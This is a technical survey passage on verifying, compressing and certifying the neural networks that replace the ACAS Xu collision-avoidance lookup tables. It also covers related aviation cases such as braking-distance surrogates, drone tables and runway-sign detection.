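Some of the measurements are suspicious, however. The shortest time for a network on the desktop is 9 nanoseconds, which is too short for one processor core to do 13,000 multiplications. Some calls probably returned without running the network, in which case the networks' true averages are higher. The original table took 123 microseconds on average, 78 times as long as a network, but Julian and colleagues found that the table and their small networks took about the same time. The program may have been reading the table from disk.

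The longest times matter for a system with a fixed deadline. On the BeagleBone Green, the slowest diagram evaluation took 5.8 milliseconds and the slowest network evaluation took 16.4. The diagram's 128 tests alone can't take 5.8 milliseconds, so the operating system probably interrupted the evaluation. Boniol and colleagues also put the diagram on a programmable chip without an operating system, where every evaluation took between 1.2 and 2.2 microseconds. The diagram for this one table used over 70% of the chip's 4 MB of internal memory, so the diagrams for all five tables would not fit together.

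### Whether the diagrams make the networks unnecessary

The diagrams contain no scores, so they can't handle encounters with several intruders, as Boniol and colleagues acknowledge. Including the score of the best advisory would take about 15 more bits and make the diagrams much larger. The researchers suggest freeing up space by separately handling the large regions where the advisory is always COC.

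The limitation also affects encounters with a single intruder, because the system needs scores to weigh several possible states and to apply online costs. With the diagrams, it would have to pick one state and use that state's advisory, even if another advisory had the best weighted total. So even if the diagrams match the table's advisories exactly, that doesn't guarantee the same behaviour as the complete ACAS Xu system.

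For these tables, a network that only names the best advisory, with a safety net for its errors, has no clear advantage over the diagrams. The diagrams give the same advisories, probably in less memory, with no network to verify. A developer who needs scores still has a reason to use a network, because the diagrams can't provide them. But the network's scores are approximate, so the weighted totals may be wrong even if the network always agrees with the table on the best advisory or has a safety net.

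The diagrams' speed advantage is also of limited use. The system issues one advisory a second, and even the slowest network can be evaluated many times in that interval. Speed matters when the system has to evaluate hundreds of states for many intruders, but it needs the scores to do that.

### The public networks against the standardized tables

Boniol and colleagues compared five of the 45 public networks, one for each previous advisory, with their tables. They reported agreement separately for states where the table gives COC and states where it gives a turn.

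| Network | Agreement in COC states | Agreement in turn states |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.8% | 57.4% |
| 2 | 96.6% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 92.3% | 68.5% |
| 4 | 98.5% | 59.6% |
| 5 | 98.2% | 59.9% |

The researchers conclude that the networks are systematically weak where correct advisories matter most. But Julian and colleagues' large network reproduced 90–94% of the turn advisories in its own table, so the general difficulty of learning turns can't fully explain the low figures.

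One certain cause of the disagreements is that Julian and colleagues did not train the networks on these tables. Katz and colleagues published their proofs about the networks in 2017, three years before the standard came out. They list nine values of $\tau$ for the networks, while the tables of Boniol and colleagues have ten. Some of the disagreements may therefore be differences between two editions of the table, which would appear even if a network reproduced the older edition perfectly.

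The networks and the test sets may also cover different values of $\tau$. Boniol and colleagues chose the first network for each table, which in the usual numbering is the one for $\tau = 0$. They describe the test sets as all the COC states and all the turn states of the tables, and do not mention a restriction to $\tau = 0$. If the test sets include every value of $\tau$, the comparison counts errors at values for which the networks were not trained.

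Such a mismatch is probably not the main cause, though. At $\tau = 0$, the table gives a turn advisory in most states at close range. With more time left, it should give COC in some of those states, where a network for $\tau = 0$ would still turn. The mismatch would therefore lower agreement in COC states too, but that agreement is above 96% for four of the five networks. If $\tau$ matters as little as the researchers infer from the order of the bits, a mismatch would have little effect on agreement in either COC or turn states. It could still lower agreement in turn states if $\tau$ mainly determines whether a turn is weak or strong.

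The COC penalty is another possible source of error, because networks trained without it give COC too often unless the system adds it back. But the penalty never applies when the previous advisory is COC. If the networks are in the usual order, network 1 handles that case, so a missing penalty would not explain why network 1 has the lowest agreement in turn states.

Damour and colleagues show better how well networks can do on the newer tables. In their box check with fixed speeds, newly trained networks of similar size had only a small fraction of the older networks' failures. The 57–70% agreement shows that the public networks are a poor substitute for the standardized tables, but it does not show that networks cannot learn them.

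### The ten properties on the table

To check a property, Boniol and colleagues build a diagram of the states it applies to and combine it with the diagrams of the table and of the forbidden outcomes. If the result is 0, no state violates the property. Otherwise, the result lists every violation. The researchers confirmed that the counterexamples they found are entries in the original tables.

Properties 3, 4, 6, 9 and 10 hold in all five tables, and property 8 holds in the only table to which it applies. The other four fail in some tables:

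| | Requirement | Original scope | Fails if the previous advisory is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | With a distant, much slower intruder, the cost of COC stays below a threshold | All 45 networks | COC, strong left or strong right |
| 2 | In the same situation, COC is not the worst advisory | All networks with a previous advisory other than COC | COC, strong left or strong right |
| 5 | With a near intruder approaching from the left, the advisory is strong right | One network: previous advisory COC, $\tau = 0$ | weak right or strong right |
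| 7 | With large vertical separation, the advisory is never a strong turn | One network: previous advisory COC, $\tau = 100$ | weak left or weak right |

Properties 5 and 7 fail only because Boniol and colleagues applied them to more cases than Katz and colleagues did. Both hold in the table when the previous advisory is COC, the only previous advisory Katz and colleagues covered for these properties. Katz and colleagues define the networks as part of each property, although Boniol and colleagues object that the original study gave no clear reason for checking so few.

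The researchers seem to have widened the scope only for the previous advisory, not for $\tau$. If they had checked property 5 at every value of $\tau$, it could hold in the table for a previous advisory of COC only if that table gave strong right even at large vertical separation. Property 7 rules that out, and the paper reports that both properties hold in this table. Both properties fail in other tables with the same grid, so their regions contain grid points and neither property holds merely for lack of points to check.

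Properties 1 and 2 pose a different problem because they concern scores, which the diagrams don't contain. The diagrams can show whether COC is the best advisory, but not whether its score is below 1,500 or is the worst of the five. Boniol and colleagues must therefore have changed the conditions, but they don't explain how. They most likely required the advisory to be COC. That would make the two properties identical, since they apply to the same encounters, and their results are indeed the same in all five tables.

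That would be a much stricter requirement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the costs are 10 for weak right, 12 for COC and at least 20 for the other advisories. COC is the second-best advisory and its cost is far below 1,500, so both original properties hold. The replacement fails because weak right is the best advisory. A failure of the replacement therefore doesn't show that the original property fails.

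The original tables still contain the scores, so anyone with access to them could check properties 1 and 2 directly. Reading all 450 million states would take about 15 hours at Boniol and colleagues' slow average of 123 microseconds per lookup, though they call verification on the tables computationally prohibitive. Anyone testing property 1 would also need to check its threshold, because the standardized tables may use a different scale for scores than the prototype did.

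So none of the reported failures is an established violation of a property as Katz and colleagues defined it, and none looks like a case where the table misses a threat. Property 5 applies at distances of 250 to 400 feet, which is within the 500 feet that define an NMAC, so at $\tau = 0$ the NMAC has already happened and no advisory can prevent it. A violation of property 7 is at worst an unnecessarily strong turn. In the encounters covered by properties 1 and 2, the intruder is at least 55,900 feet away, but the ownship can cover that distance in less than 50 seconds if it flies straight towards the intruder, so an early turn may be reasonable. The table also satisfies property 3, which rules out COC when a close intruder is straight ahead and approaching.

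The positive results cover only grid points, and the paper doesn't report how many each property's region contains. In Jia and Rinard's table, property 9 applied to just 60 states. The result for property 8 is still informative. Katz and colleagues found that the network violated this property and contradicted its own table. The standardized table for the same previous advisory satisfies the property, which supports their decision to blame the network rather than the property.

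Boniol and colleagues also added their own property, which requires COC when an intruder is directly behind on nearly the same heading and no faster than the ownship. It holds in all five tables. They give it as an example of a condition that relates two inputs, here the two speeds, and argue that such conditions are hard for network verifiers. This one is not hard, because Reluplex accepts any linear constraint on the inputs, including $v_{int} \le v_{own}$.

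### Choosing between the table and the properties

Boniol and colleagues ask whether ACAS Xu should be checked against the table or against higher-level requirements that describe what the system is supposed to do. If the table is the reference, any property it violates is wrong or needs a narrower scope. Otherwise, the table is wrong wherever it violates a property, and a system that matches it exactly reproduces its faults.

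The table's scores account for both collision risk and unnecessary turns in every state, which a short property can't do. The best advisory may depend on the turn the aircraft is already making, so even a sensible-sounding rule like "never order a strong turn when vertical separation is large" may be wrong in some states. Researchers can also misjudge what a good system does, as Katz and colleagues did with property 2.

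The table has also undergone more validation than the properties, though much of the published evidence concerns earlier versions. Julian and colleagues simulated the prototype in millions of encounters with sensor noise. NASA's 2014 flight test showed that an early ACAS Xu worked on a real aircraft, but a flight test can cover only a tiny fraction of the table's entries. RTCA and EUROCAE later adopted the system as a standard, which gives manufacturers an agreed reference but doesn't prove that each entry is the best choice.

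Formal analysis can test a table without relying on the model that produced it. Katz and colleagues cite an earlier study of an ACAS X controller in table form. Its researchers first proved in which situations an advisory prevents every NMAC, then compared these with the situations where the table gives that advisory. The study covered vertical advisories, so its results don't apply to the horizontal tables.

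Checking a network against properties is useful because the table itself can be wrong. The prototype's table gave premature COCs until its developers changed the scores, and a network that agreed perfectly with the earlier table would have had the same fault. The developers found the fault by measuring how often the complete system split its alerts. The requirement to limit split alerts doesn't come from the table.

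The two positions conflict less if they apply to different stages of development. Someone who compresses the table should treat it as the requirement, because changing individual advisories to satisfy a property would create a different system that needs its own validation. The table's designers should treat a violated property as a reason to investigate. They can compare the scores of the table's advisory and the one the property requires, and simulate the encounter with each. If the required advisory leads to fewer collisions without too many additional alerts, they should correct the table and compress it again.

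## What the hybrid design offers a certification authority

Before a new system can fly, its developers have to convince a certification authority that it works safely. The hybrid controller combines neural networks with a safety net for their errors. Damour and colleagues organized their evidence for it as an assurance case, a structured argument that leads from test results, proofs and documents to a claim about a system. The full case has about 120 elements. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* presents three parts of it: how the team set the requirements, how it deals with the networks' errors, and how it confirms that the result is fit for use.

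### The argument step by step

Each claim in an assurance case rests on evidence and on reasoning that connects the two. In condensed form, the main argument has four steps:

| Claim | Evidence | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| The table's advisories are the accepted behaviour | The ACAS Xu standard, which includes the tables | The authorities have recognized the standard |
| Outside the stored boxes, the networks give only advisories that the table allows | The verification tools' result for each box | Any box without a proof goes into the safety net |
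| Inside the stored boxes, the controller gives the table's advisory | The safety net's contents and the tests of the check module | Both are conventional software, which existing standards cover |
| The hybrid controller meets its functional requirements | The three claims above | The boxes cover the whole input space |

ARP4754A, the standard for developing aircraft systems, requires developers to define what the system must do. This is difficult, but under the first claim they can adopt the table's advisories as that definition. The paper leaves out the performance requirements, which are a separate claim.

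The table also helps with robustness. Damour and colleagues start from the principle that developers should identify the real situations a system can't handle and provide a remedy for each. For the hybrid controller, these situations are the boxes without a proof, and the remedy is the safety net.

The notation also includes defeaters, which are reasons why a conclusion might be false despite the evidence. Damour and colleagues record one against their own argument, which is that the properties the developers checked might be wrong or incomplete, because nobody can trace a network's weights back to requirements. Showing that the networks reproduce the tables may therefore not be enough, even though the authorities have accepted the tables. The researchers respond with simulation tests that compare the hybrid controller with the real table in many encounter geometries.

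These tests can reveal differences that the box check permits. For example, a network may start a turn at a slightly different distance than the table does, and a simulation would show whether this affects the flight path. The tests could also expose a bug in the check module. But they can't reveal that the table itself is wrong, because both systems would then make the same mistake. To find such errors, the developers would have to judge the outcomes by an independent measure, such as the number of NMACs. The paper's conclusion lists simulation and reachability analysis as evidence still to be completed.

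A second aim of the assurance case is to show that the developers worked in a disciplined way. This matters even if they check every output against the table, because that check can't reveal that they chose the wrong reference or misread the standard. A disciplined process makes such mistakes less likely.

Some of the same researchers developed the argument further in *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* (Gabreau, Gauffriau et al., 2022). They turned it into templates, called patterns, that other projects could fill in with their own evidence, and applied them to ACAS Xu. They based the patterns on an unpublished draft of the coming industry standard for machine learning. In a disclaimer, they call their work a free interpretation of that draft and warn that parts of the argument may have to change.

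### The objectives in EASA's guidance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has described what it expects from applicants in a concept paper on machine learning, which is guidance and not yet law. EASA published Issue 02 in 2024. It extends the usual development process, in which each design stage has a matching test stage, with stages for training a model and verifying the result. Christensen and colleagues compared their safety nets for HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS with its objectives and singled out three:

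| Objective in Issue 02 | What the applicant must provide | Number in Proposed Issue 03 |
|---|---|---|
| LM-04 | A quantified bound on the generalization gap | S-LM-06 and SU-LM-14 |
| LM-10 | Requirements-based verification of the trained model | SU-LM-11 |
| IMP-11 | Requirements-based verification of the inference model, the version that runs in the finished system | SU-IMP-06 and SU-IMP-07 |

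Developers usually have to estimate the generalization gap, the extra error a model makes in use, from a sample. If a network passes $n$ independent tests without a failure, its error rate $p$ satisfies, with 95% confidence,

$$(1-p)^n \ge 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \lesssim \frac{3}{n}.$$

A million successful tests would therefore only show that the error rate is below about three in a million. That rate would still allow about 109 wrong advisories across VerticalCAS's 36 million grid points. Developers can calculate bounds from statistical learning theory without a separate test, but these are usually even looser. EASA acknowledges in the concept paper that they are typically too loose for large networks.

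The hybrid makes no errors on the grid, so its gap there is zero and does not have to be estimated. Comparing the network with the table at every grid point also serves as requirements-based verification, because each table entry is a requirement.

The data are also easier to justify. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* that developers must define an operational design domain (the conditions under which the learned component has to work) and show that their data represent it completely. If the domain is the table's grid, developers can show completeness by counting the entries.

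The MLEAP project, which EASA funded to study the approval of machine learning, used ACAS Xu as an example for this step. According to Christensen and colleagues, the project's 2024 final report defined the domain by the network's inputs, such as distance, angles and speeds. They adopted this definition because they could take the ranges directly from the ACAS Xu standard.

Christensen and colleagues note that the framework of Werner and colleagues defines the domain to include the weather, the time of day and the pilot's reaction time as well. They consider this definition equivalent to MLEAP's in the aspects relevant to their work. But the table does not include the pilot's reaction time, so running the network on every grid point covers the whole domain only under MLEAP's definition. In the closed-loop analysis of VerticalCAS, delayed pilot responses were enough to make NMACs reachable.

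### Whether the objectives are met "by construction"

Christensen and colleagues claim that their design meets these objectives "by construction", whichever network it uses. This is true of the design itself, because the safety net corrects every error on the grid, but an authority approves a program running on a particular computer.

The difference matters most for IMP-11, which concerns the inference model. The researchers ran their networks in PyTorch, a research library, on a workstation. An aircraft would need a version translated to run on certified hardware, and the developers would have to repeat the comparison there. This is feasible, since the larger VerticalCAS networks would need about 16 hours to process all 36 million points on a BeagleBone Green. That estimate is based on the speed of a standard ACAS Xu network on the same device and assumes that the time grows in proportion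 to the number of parameters. Until someone repeats the comparison, the design offers a practical way to meet IMP-11 but doesn't meet it yet.

Using one run both to build the safety net and to verify it can also hide errors in reading the table. If the program read the two angles in the wrong order, it would not crash, because both have 41 values in HorizontalCAS. It would train the networks on a scrambled table, store their errors relative to that table and report perfect agreement. A separately written program should therefore compare the finished controller with the original table.

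Christensen and colleagues also count at least eight objectives as by-products of the same run. EASA expects evidence that a model is stable and robust throughout its domain, but perfect agreement with a table doesn't show stability. The HorizontalCAS grid has distances of 7,000 and 9,000 feet, so the system treats a measured 7,999 feet as 7,000 and 8,001 feet as 9,000. If the table prescribes a turn at one grid distance and COC at the other, a difference of two feet changes the decision. An authority might accept this because the table behaves the same way, but the justification would then have to come from the tests of the table.

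In Proposed Issue 03, EASA divides the objective on generalization into a bound that applicants derive in advance (S-LM-06) and a later check (SU-LM-14). Christensen and colleagues claim to meet only the second, because the usual bounds are too loose for the first. They may be able to claim the first as well. Their training data contain every grid point exactly once, so any network's error on the training data equals its average error on the grid, and the generalization gap is zero before training starts. For the complete hybrid, the developers also know in advance that the error itself will be zero. It is an open question whether EASA would accept this argument.

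The paper's abstract says that EASA's guidelines require fully correct output, while its introduction says that safety nets go beyond what the guidelines require. The introduction is closer to the paper's own account of LM-04, which requires a quantified bound but not a bound of zero.

### What developers would still have to show

Agreement on the grid is not enough if the original system interpolates between grid points. An applicant who rounds the inputs would therefore have to cite the passage of the standard that prescribes a lookup at the nearest grid point. An applicant who relies on the box check to cover inputs between grid points would have to extend the proofs beyond $\tau = 0$.

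The check module is conventional code, so DO-178C already defines how to develop and test it. Damour and colleagues also compare the safety net to the approved fallback systems that aircraft often carry. This comparison is only partly right, because a conventional monitor can detect a failure that nobody expected, while the check module recognizes only the errors that the developers found before the flight. If a memory fault changes one of the network's weights, the controller will pass on the wrong advisory. Protecting against such faults requires a separate safeguard, such as regular checks that the stored weights haven't changed.

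An authority would also need to know the longest possible response time on the aircraft's computer. Christensen and colleagues measured average times on a workstation. The graphics processor averaged 33 microseconds for HorizontalCAS and 57 for VerticalCAS, slower than the main processor because moving data to and from the graphics processor takes more time than it saves on such small networks. All these times are far below the one-second limit, but an average doesn't rule out a rare slow response. The search through the safety net also needs its own time limit. Damour and colleagues planned to put their controller on an embedded board to complete their evidence.

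Errors in the verification tools could also invalidate the argument. If DeepPoly or one of the exact solvers wrongly reports that a box is safe, the box never enters the safety net, and no later step would detect the mistake. DO-178C requires developers to qualify a tool, which means showing that it is reliable enough for its task, unless they verify its output in some other way. Proofs that a small independent program can check would provide that verification, but these tools were not designed to produce them. Checking is much easier at the grid points, where a second program can repeat the comparison.

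Even with all this evidence, the authority would have approved only one component. According to a comparison by Christensen and colleagues, the standardized ACAS Xu orders turns towards a specific target track angle, combines horizontal with vertical advisories and accounts for coordination with other aircraft. The five advisories of HorizontalCAS are a simplified substitute for these functions. A system that uses the hybrid controller would still have to meet the standard's requirements for them.

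### The standard for machine learning in aviation

Existing standards don't explain how to develop a learned component, so the industry is writing a new one. Two standards bodies, SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, set up a joint committee for this in 2019, known as G-34 at SAE and WG-114 at EUROCAE. The document is numbered ARP6983 at SAE and ED-324 at EUROCAE. Earlier papers call it AS6983, but SAE Update (2024) uses ARP6983 for draft 5B.

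The standard is behind schedule. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September 2025. In August 2025, slides from SAE International (2025) gave a publication target of June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the document as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. The committee plans to publish three supporting reports, including one on use cases, by mid-2027.

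The first issue may not cover ACAS Xu. SAE International limits it to systems that use supervised learning, do not change in service, and are at design assurance level C or below. Networks trained on a table meet the first two conditions. The levels run from E to A, and the evidence required increases with the harm a failure could cause. Christensen and colleagues write that a wrong advisory could have catastrophic consequences, which would call for a level above C. They also report that researchers have reconciled machine learning with conventional development standards only up to level C, for example in a system that recognizes runway signs.

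### EASA's rules and the approval status

EASA's rules are at an earlier stage. Its rulemaking task, RMT.0742, has two steps, according to an announcement reprinted in Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. The first proposal, NPA 2025-07, contains a general framework for trustworthy AI that follows the European Union's AI Act. The second will apply this framework to different areas of aviation. Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that EASA had not yet responded to the comments on the first proposal or issued the second.

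EASA is also revising the concept paper. It accepted comments on Proposed Issue 03 until 12 August and planned to consolidate the text afterwards, so the new objective numbers may not be final (EASA, 2026). Issue 02 covers AI that assists people or works with them. Proposed Issue 03 adds advanced automation, where the human user may be remote or absent. Christensen and colleagues assume that a pilot decides whether to follow each advisory, but an unmanned aircraft may carry out advisories automatically. Such an aircraft might need to meet the objectives for advanced automation, which the mapping to Issue 02 doesn't address.

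No authority is publicly known to have approved a version of ACAS Xu that uses neural networks. Werner and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that aviation had no certification process for AI-based systems. Pagetti (2023), who co-wrote both assurance cases, lists the project as "Academic ACAS Xu" in an overview of her group's use cases. A manufacturer that needs a smaller table before the new standard is ready could use an exact compression method without machine learning, such as the binary decision diagrams. These are conventional software, so their developers could seek approval under DO-178C.

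## Which other networks could be verified this way

Developers can only store a network's errors if they know where the errors are. For ACAS Xu, they can find every error because the table existed before the networks did. The method also depends on several other conditions, which are easy to overlook because ACAS Xu meets them.

| Condition | In ACAS Xu | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| There is a reference answer for every permitted input | The table has an entry for every grid point | Some of the network's errors remain unknown |
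| There are few inputs, with limited ranges and a physical meaning | Seven variables, such as distance and speed | Developers can't run the network on every input or judge the effect of rounding |
| The authorities accept the reference before training | The tables belong to a published standard | Full agreement only shows that the network copies something nobody has approved |
| The network is small enough to analyse | 300 hidden units per network | Proofs over continuous regions take too long |
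| The aircraft has enough memory for the exceptions | Roughly 89 MB for network and safety net, with a limit of 120 MB | Developers know the errors but can't correct them in flight |
| The requirement concerns the network's output | The advisory must match the table's | The proof also needs a model of the aircraft, the sensors and other traffic |

Developers can easily obtain a reference that nobody has accepted as correct. They often train a small network to imitate a large one, and they can run the large one on any input. If the inputs form a small grid, they could store the large network's output in a safety net for every input where the two networks disagree. The small network and its safety net would then reproduce the large network exactly, including its mistakes.

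Network size matters less than it may seem. Checking a bigger network at grid points just takes longer, and only proofs over continuous regions depend on the network's internal structure. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) argues that such proofs are intractable for networks with more than a few thousand neurons because the problem is NP-complete. But NP-completeness describes the hardest cases, and the others vary widely in difficulty. Even among the small ACAS Xu networks, ANITI's proofs for the same boxes took from 26 minutes to five days.

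### Networks that replace an engineering program

Aircraft manufacturers have programs that calculate quantities such as the distance an aircraft needs to brake after landing. The authorities have validated these programs, but the programs need too much memory and computing time for an aircraft's computers. *Over-estimation guarantees for Surrogate Neural Networks for Braking Distance Estimation* (Ducoffe, 2022) describes research at Airbus on training small networks, called surrogates, to imitate the programs so that the calculations can be done on board. A typical surrogate has about 50,000 parameters.

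Developers can run the original program for any input but may not be able to list all its results. Suppose a program has eight inputs with 20 values each and takes one second per run. A complete table would require $20^8$, or 25.6 billion, runs, which would take one processor about 800 years. Ten thousand processors could finish in a month, but a ninth input with 20 values would increase that to 20 months.

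A complete list of outputs at grid points doesn't determine what the program does between them. ACAS Xu handles the points in between by looking up the nearest grid point. For braking distances, developers can use the fact that landing faster never shortens the distance (monotonicity). Gauffriau, Malgouyres and Ducoffe (2021) base a proof on this property in *Overestimation learning with guarantees*. They aim for a network that never predicts too short a distance, because an aircraft that needs more runway than predicted may run off the end.

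They divide the input space into boxes. Let $y$ be the corner of a box where every input has its lowest value and $y'$ the corner where every input has its highest. The network $g$ must also be monotone, and at the lower corner it must already reach the reference value $f$ of the upper corner, so $g(y) \ge f(y')$. For every input $x$ in the box, it follows that

$$g(x) \ge g(y) \ge f(y') \ge f(x).$$

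The first and last steps hold because both functions are monotone. One comparison per box thus covers infinitely many inputs.

A simplified example shows how much this reduces accuracy. An aircraft that slows down by 2 metres per second every second needs $v^2/4$ metres to stop from a speed of $v$ metres per second. It needs 625 metres from a speed of 50 and 900 metres from a speed of 60. If the boxes are 10 metres per second wide, the network must give at least 900 metres at a speed of 50, which is 275 metres too much. If the boxes are half as wide, it must give at least 756 metres, which is 131 metres too much.

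Smaller boxes make the estimate more accurate, but their number grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Gauffriau and his co-authors therefore split only the boxes where the reference still varies a lot. To make the network monotone, they allow only non-negative weights and an activation function that never decreases. They use an S-shaped function instead of ReLU, which also never decreases, because a ReLU network with non-negative weights can only represent convex functions, whose slope never falls.

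The guarantee made the network much less accurate on Airbus's own data. Ducoffe reports a root mean squared error of 445.7, presumably in metres, compared with 3.3 for an ordinary network. An ordinary network trained to give 300 more than the reference had an error of 302.6, but there was no proof that adding 300 would keep every estimate from being too short. Gauffriau and colleagues point out that a lookup table of the corner values would give a closer estimate than their network and would also never be too short. As with ACAS Xu, the reason to use a network is that the table may not fit in memory.

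Ducoffe also presents a method that doesn't require a monotone network. A verification tool calculates bounds on the network's output over each box, and developers compare these with the reference values at the corners. This is much like the box check for ACAS Xu, with distances instead of advisories. The method needs no extra runs of the reference program, even if the tool must split a box further to get tighter bounds.

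The proofs rely on the reference program being monotone. They also allow large errors in the safe direction, so a verified network can still be useless to a pilot choosing a runway.

*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, describes a similar case, in which Collins Aerospace uses a compact network in place of a slow algorithm to recommend cruising altitudes. The US Federal Aviation Administration has already agreed with the company on what evidence would show compliance, including a description of the training data and test results for the network. The agreement is for design assurance level D, the second lowest, because the pilot only receives a recommendation. At that level, the company did not need a proof for every input.

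### A table for small drones

The networks that Irfan and colleagues trained for ACAS sXu have a complete table. It has 121 million states, about as many as the ACAS Xu prototype's table, so checking agreement at every grid point is just as easy.

Correcting the networks' errors would take much more memory than the networks themselves. The 50 networks take up 792 kB, but they agree with the table in 94.4% of states, which leaves about 6.8 million states where they give the wrong advisory. At four bytes per state, a safety net would take up 27 MB, 34 times as much as the networks. A plain array of all the advisories, at three bits each, would take up 45 MB. Small drones have little memory, so even 27 MB might be too much. Better-trained networks would need a smaller safety net, and decision diagrams might avoid the need for one.

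Irfan and his co-authors examined how the networks behave between grid points and whether they keep aircraft apart, but did not build a safety net.

To check the regions between grid points, they grouped neighbouring points with the same advisory in the table into larger boxes, then used the verification tool Marabou to check whether the network gives that advisory throughout each box. If it didn't, they split the box and checked the pieces, until each side was down to 5% of the variable's range. They counted any piece that still failed as entirely wrong, even if the network erred in only a small part of it.

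They tested a random sample of 36,375 boxes, about 1% of the total. In the median network, 99.66% of the tested volume passed, but in the worst network only 67.03% did. The boxes exclude the gaps between points with different advisories, because the network has to switch somewhere in those gaps. The percentages therefore don't reflect errors where the advisory changes.

A complete check would have been feasible. Most queries averaged 14 seconds on four processor threads, so checking all 3.4 million boxes one after another would take about a year and a half. Running a hundred queries at a time would reduce that to less than a week.

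The researchers used Julian and Kochenderfer's forward analysis to find out whether the aircraft can collide. They fixed the drone's speed at 186 feet per second and the intruder's at 142. A grid of 6.9 million cells was too coarse to give a result. With 34.6 million cells, they proved that the aircraft are at least 1,000 feet apart when they lose vertical separation, if the intruder flies straight and the drone turns at exactly the assumed rates.

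They ran the same analysis on the table and repeated both analyses with less precise turns. The figures below are the horizontal separations, in feet, that the analysis could guarantee. Any value of 500 or more rules out an NMAC.

| Permitted deviation in turn rate | Networks, different altitudes at first | Table, different altitudes at first | Networks, same altitude | Table, same altitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
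| 0°/s | 1,000 | 781 | 2,601 | 2,756 |
| 0.1°/s | 819 | 410 | 2,545 | 1,789 |
| 0.2°/s | 475 | 280 | 2,438 | 1,778 |
| 0.3°/s | – | – | 993 | 541 |
| 0.4°/s | – | – | 922 | 485 |
| 0.5°/s | – | – | 820 | 460 |

Whenever the analysis could prove the table safe, it could also prove the networks safe. Irfan and colleagues take this as a sign that replacing the table doesn't reduce safety. The result doesn't show that the networks are safer than the table, because the over-approximation may be coarser for the table.

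The proof applies to one of the 72 pairs of speeds in the table. In that pair, the intruder is slower than the drone, but in most of the collisions Bak and Tran found with the ACAS Xu networks, the intruder was much faster.

### A controller that learned without a table

*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) examines an automatic emergency brake for cars. One network estimates the distance to an obstacle from a camera image. A second network, the controller, uses this estimate and the car's speed to decide 20 times a second how hard to brake. The controller was trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error that rewards actions that lead to good results. The car must stop before it reaches the obstacle.

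The controller has only two inputs, distance and speed, which is fewer than ACAS Xu has. A computer could quickly run it on all million combinations of a thousand distances and a thousand speeds and record the command it gives for each, but nobody has a list of correct commands to compare them with. Many braking commands may be acceptable in the same situation, and whether one is acceptable depends on what the car does next.

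Developers could derive a partial specification from the physics of braking. A command is acceptable if the car can still stop in time by braking as hard as possible from the next step on. For a speed $v$, a distance $d$, a commanded deceleration $b$, a maximum deceleration $B$ and a step of $t$ seconds, this means

$$\frac{(v - bt)^2}{2B} \;\le\; d - vt + \tfrac{1}{2}bt^2.$$

The left side is the distance the car needs to stop after the step, and the right side is the distance it has left. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second and can brake at up to 8 metres per second squared, with a step of 0.05 seconds. At 40 metres from the obstacle, every command is acceptable, including not braking. At 25.5 metres, the car has to brake at a minimum of about 4 metres per second squared.

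This condition works like the control envelopes that Teuber and colleagues used for collision avoidance. If the controller satisfies it in every state from which the car can still stop, the car never hits the obstacle, as long as the model of the brakes is right. On a wet road $B$ is lower, so the same controller may fail. The authorities would have to accept a model of the car instead of a table. The condition also doesn't rule out unnecessary braking, so a controller that always brakes as hard as possible satisfies it.

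The controller acts on a distance estimated from camera images, so a proof for the whole car also has to cover every image the camera might produce at each distance. The 2026 paper uses a learned model to generate images for a given distance and speed, and tests how closely they match held-out real frames. A proof that uses such a model applies to a car that receives generated images. How far it applies to the real car depends on how well the model reproduces what the camera records, including in rare conditions such as glare.

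### Reading runway signs

*Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel) describes a network that finds airport signs in camera images. Its input has a fixed size and a limited set of values, so in principle all possible images could be listed, but the list would be far too long to use.

Take a small greyscale image with 28 × 28 pixels, or 784 in all, each with 256 possible levels of brightness. The number of different images is

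$$256^{784} = 10^{784 \times \log_{10} 256} \approx 10^{1888}.$$

The ACAS Xu prototype has 120 million states, or about $10^8$. Image networks have far more possible inputs. Even if every pixel is either black or white, there are about $10^{236}$ possible 28 × 28 images. The sign network takes 128 × 128 colour images, each with 49,152 values, so it has about $10^{118{,}370}$ possible inputs. At a rate of $10^{20}$ images per second for each of the roughly $10^{80}$ atoms in the observable universe, a check that began at the Big Bang would have covered fewer than $10^{118}$ images by now.

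Dividing the input space into boxes doesn't help here as it does for ACAS Xu, because a box with five inputs has 32 corners, while one with 784 inputs has $2^{784}$. Pixel values also lack the physical meaning of a distance or an angle. Engineers can calculate how far the intruder shifts when a bearing is rounded by a few degrees. But if the camera moves slightly to one side, many pixels along the edges of the sign change drastically, even though the right answer stays the same.

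Even if developers had unlimited computing power and could run the network on every possible image, they would still need to know the correct output for each one. No formula defines which arrangements of pixels count as a sign. Most of the images are random noise, and others show a sign half hidden by snow, or so far away that people would disagree about what it says.

The requirements in this case study are therefore much looser than a lookup table. The network has to work in "normal lighting conditions", recognize signs between 10 and 30 pixels high, and detect signs with an average precision above 95%. The researchers treat the training images as detailed requirements and review them for accuracy and consistency. They made 500 images with a flight simulator and used 275 of them for training.

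A precision target also doesn't determine which signs the network may misread. Whether 95% is enough depends on how the aircraft uses the result. Dmitriev and his co-authors assign level D to a version that reads signs aloud to the pilot, level C to one that can brake the aircraft automatically, and level B or A to one that guides an autonomous aircraft. Misreading one sign in 20 might be tolerable when the network only reads signs aloud to a pilot, but hardly when the aircraft has no pilot.

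The researchers also collected about 50 real images from videos. Suppose each image shows one sign and the network reads all 50 correctly. A network with a true precision of 95% has about an 8% chance of doing this ($0.95^{50}$), so the result would fall just short of establishing the target with 95% confidence. That would take 59 images, all read correctly. Frames from the same video also resemble each other, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent images.

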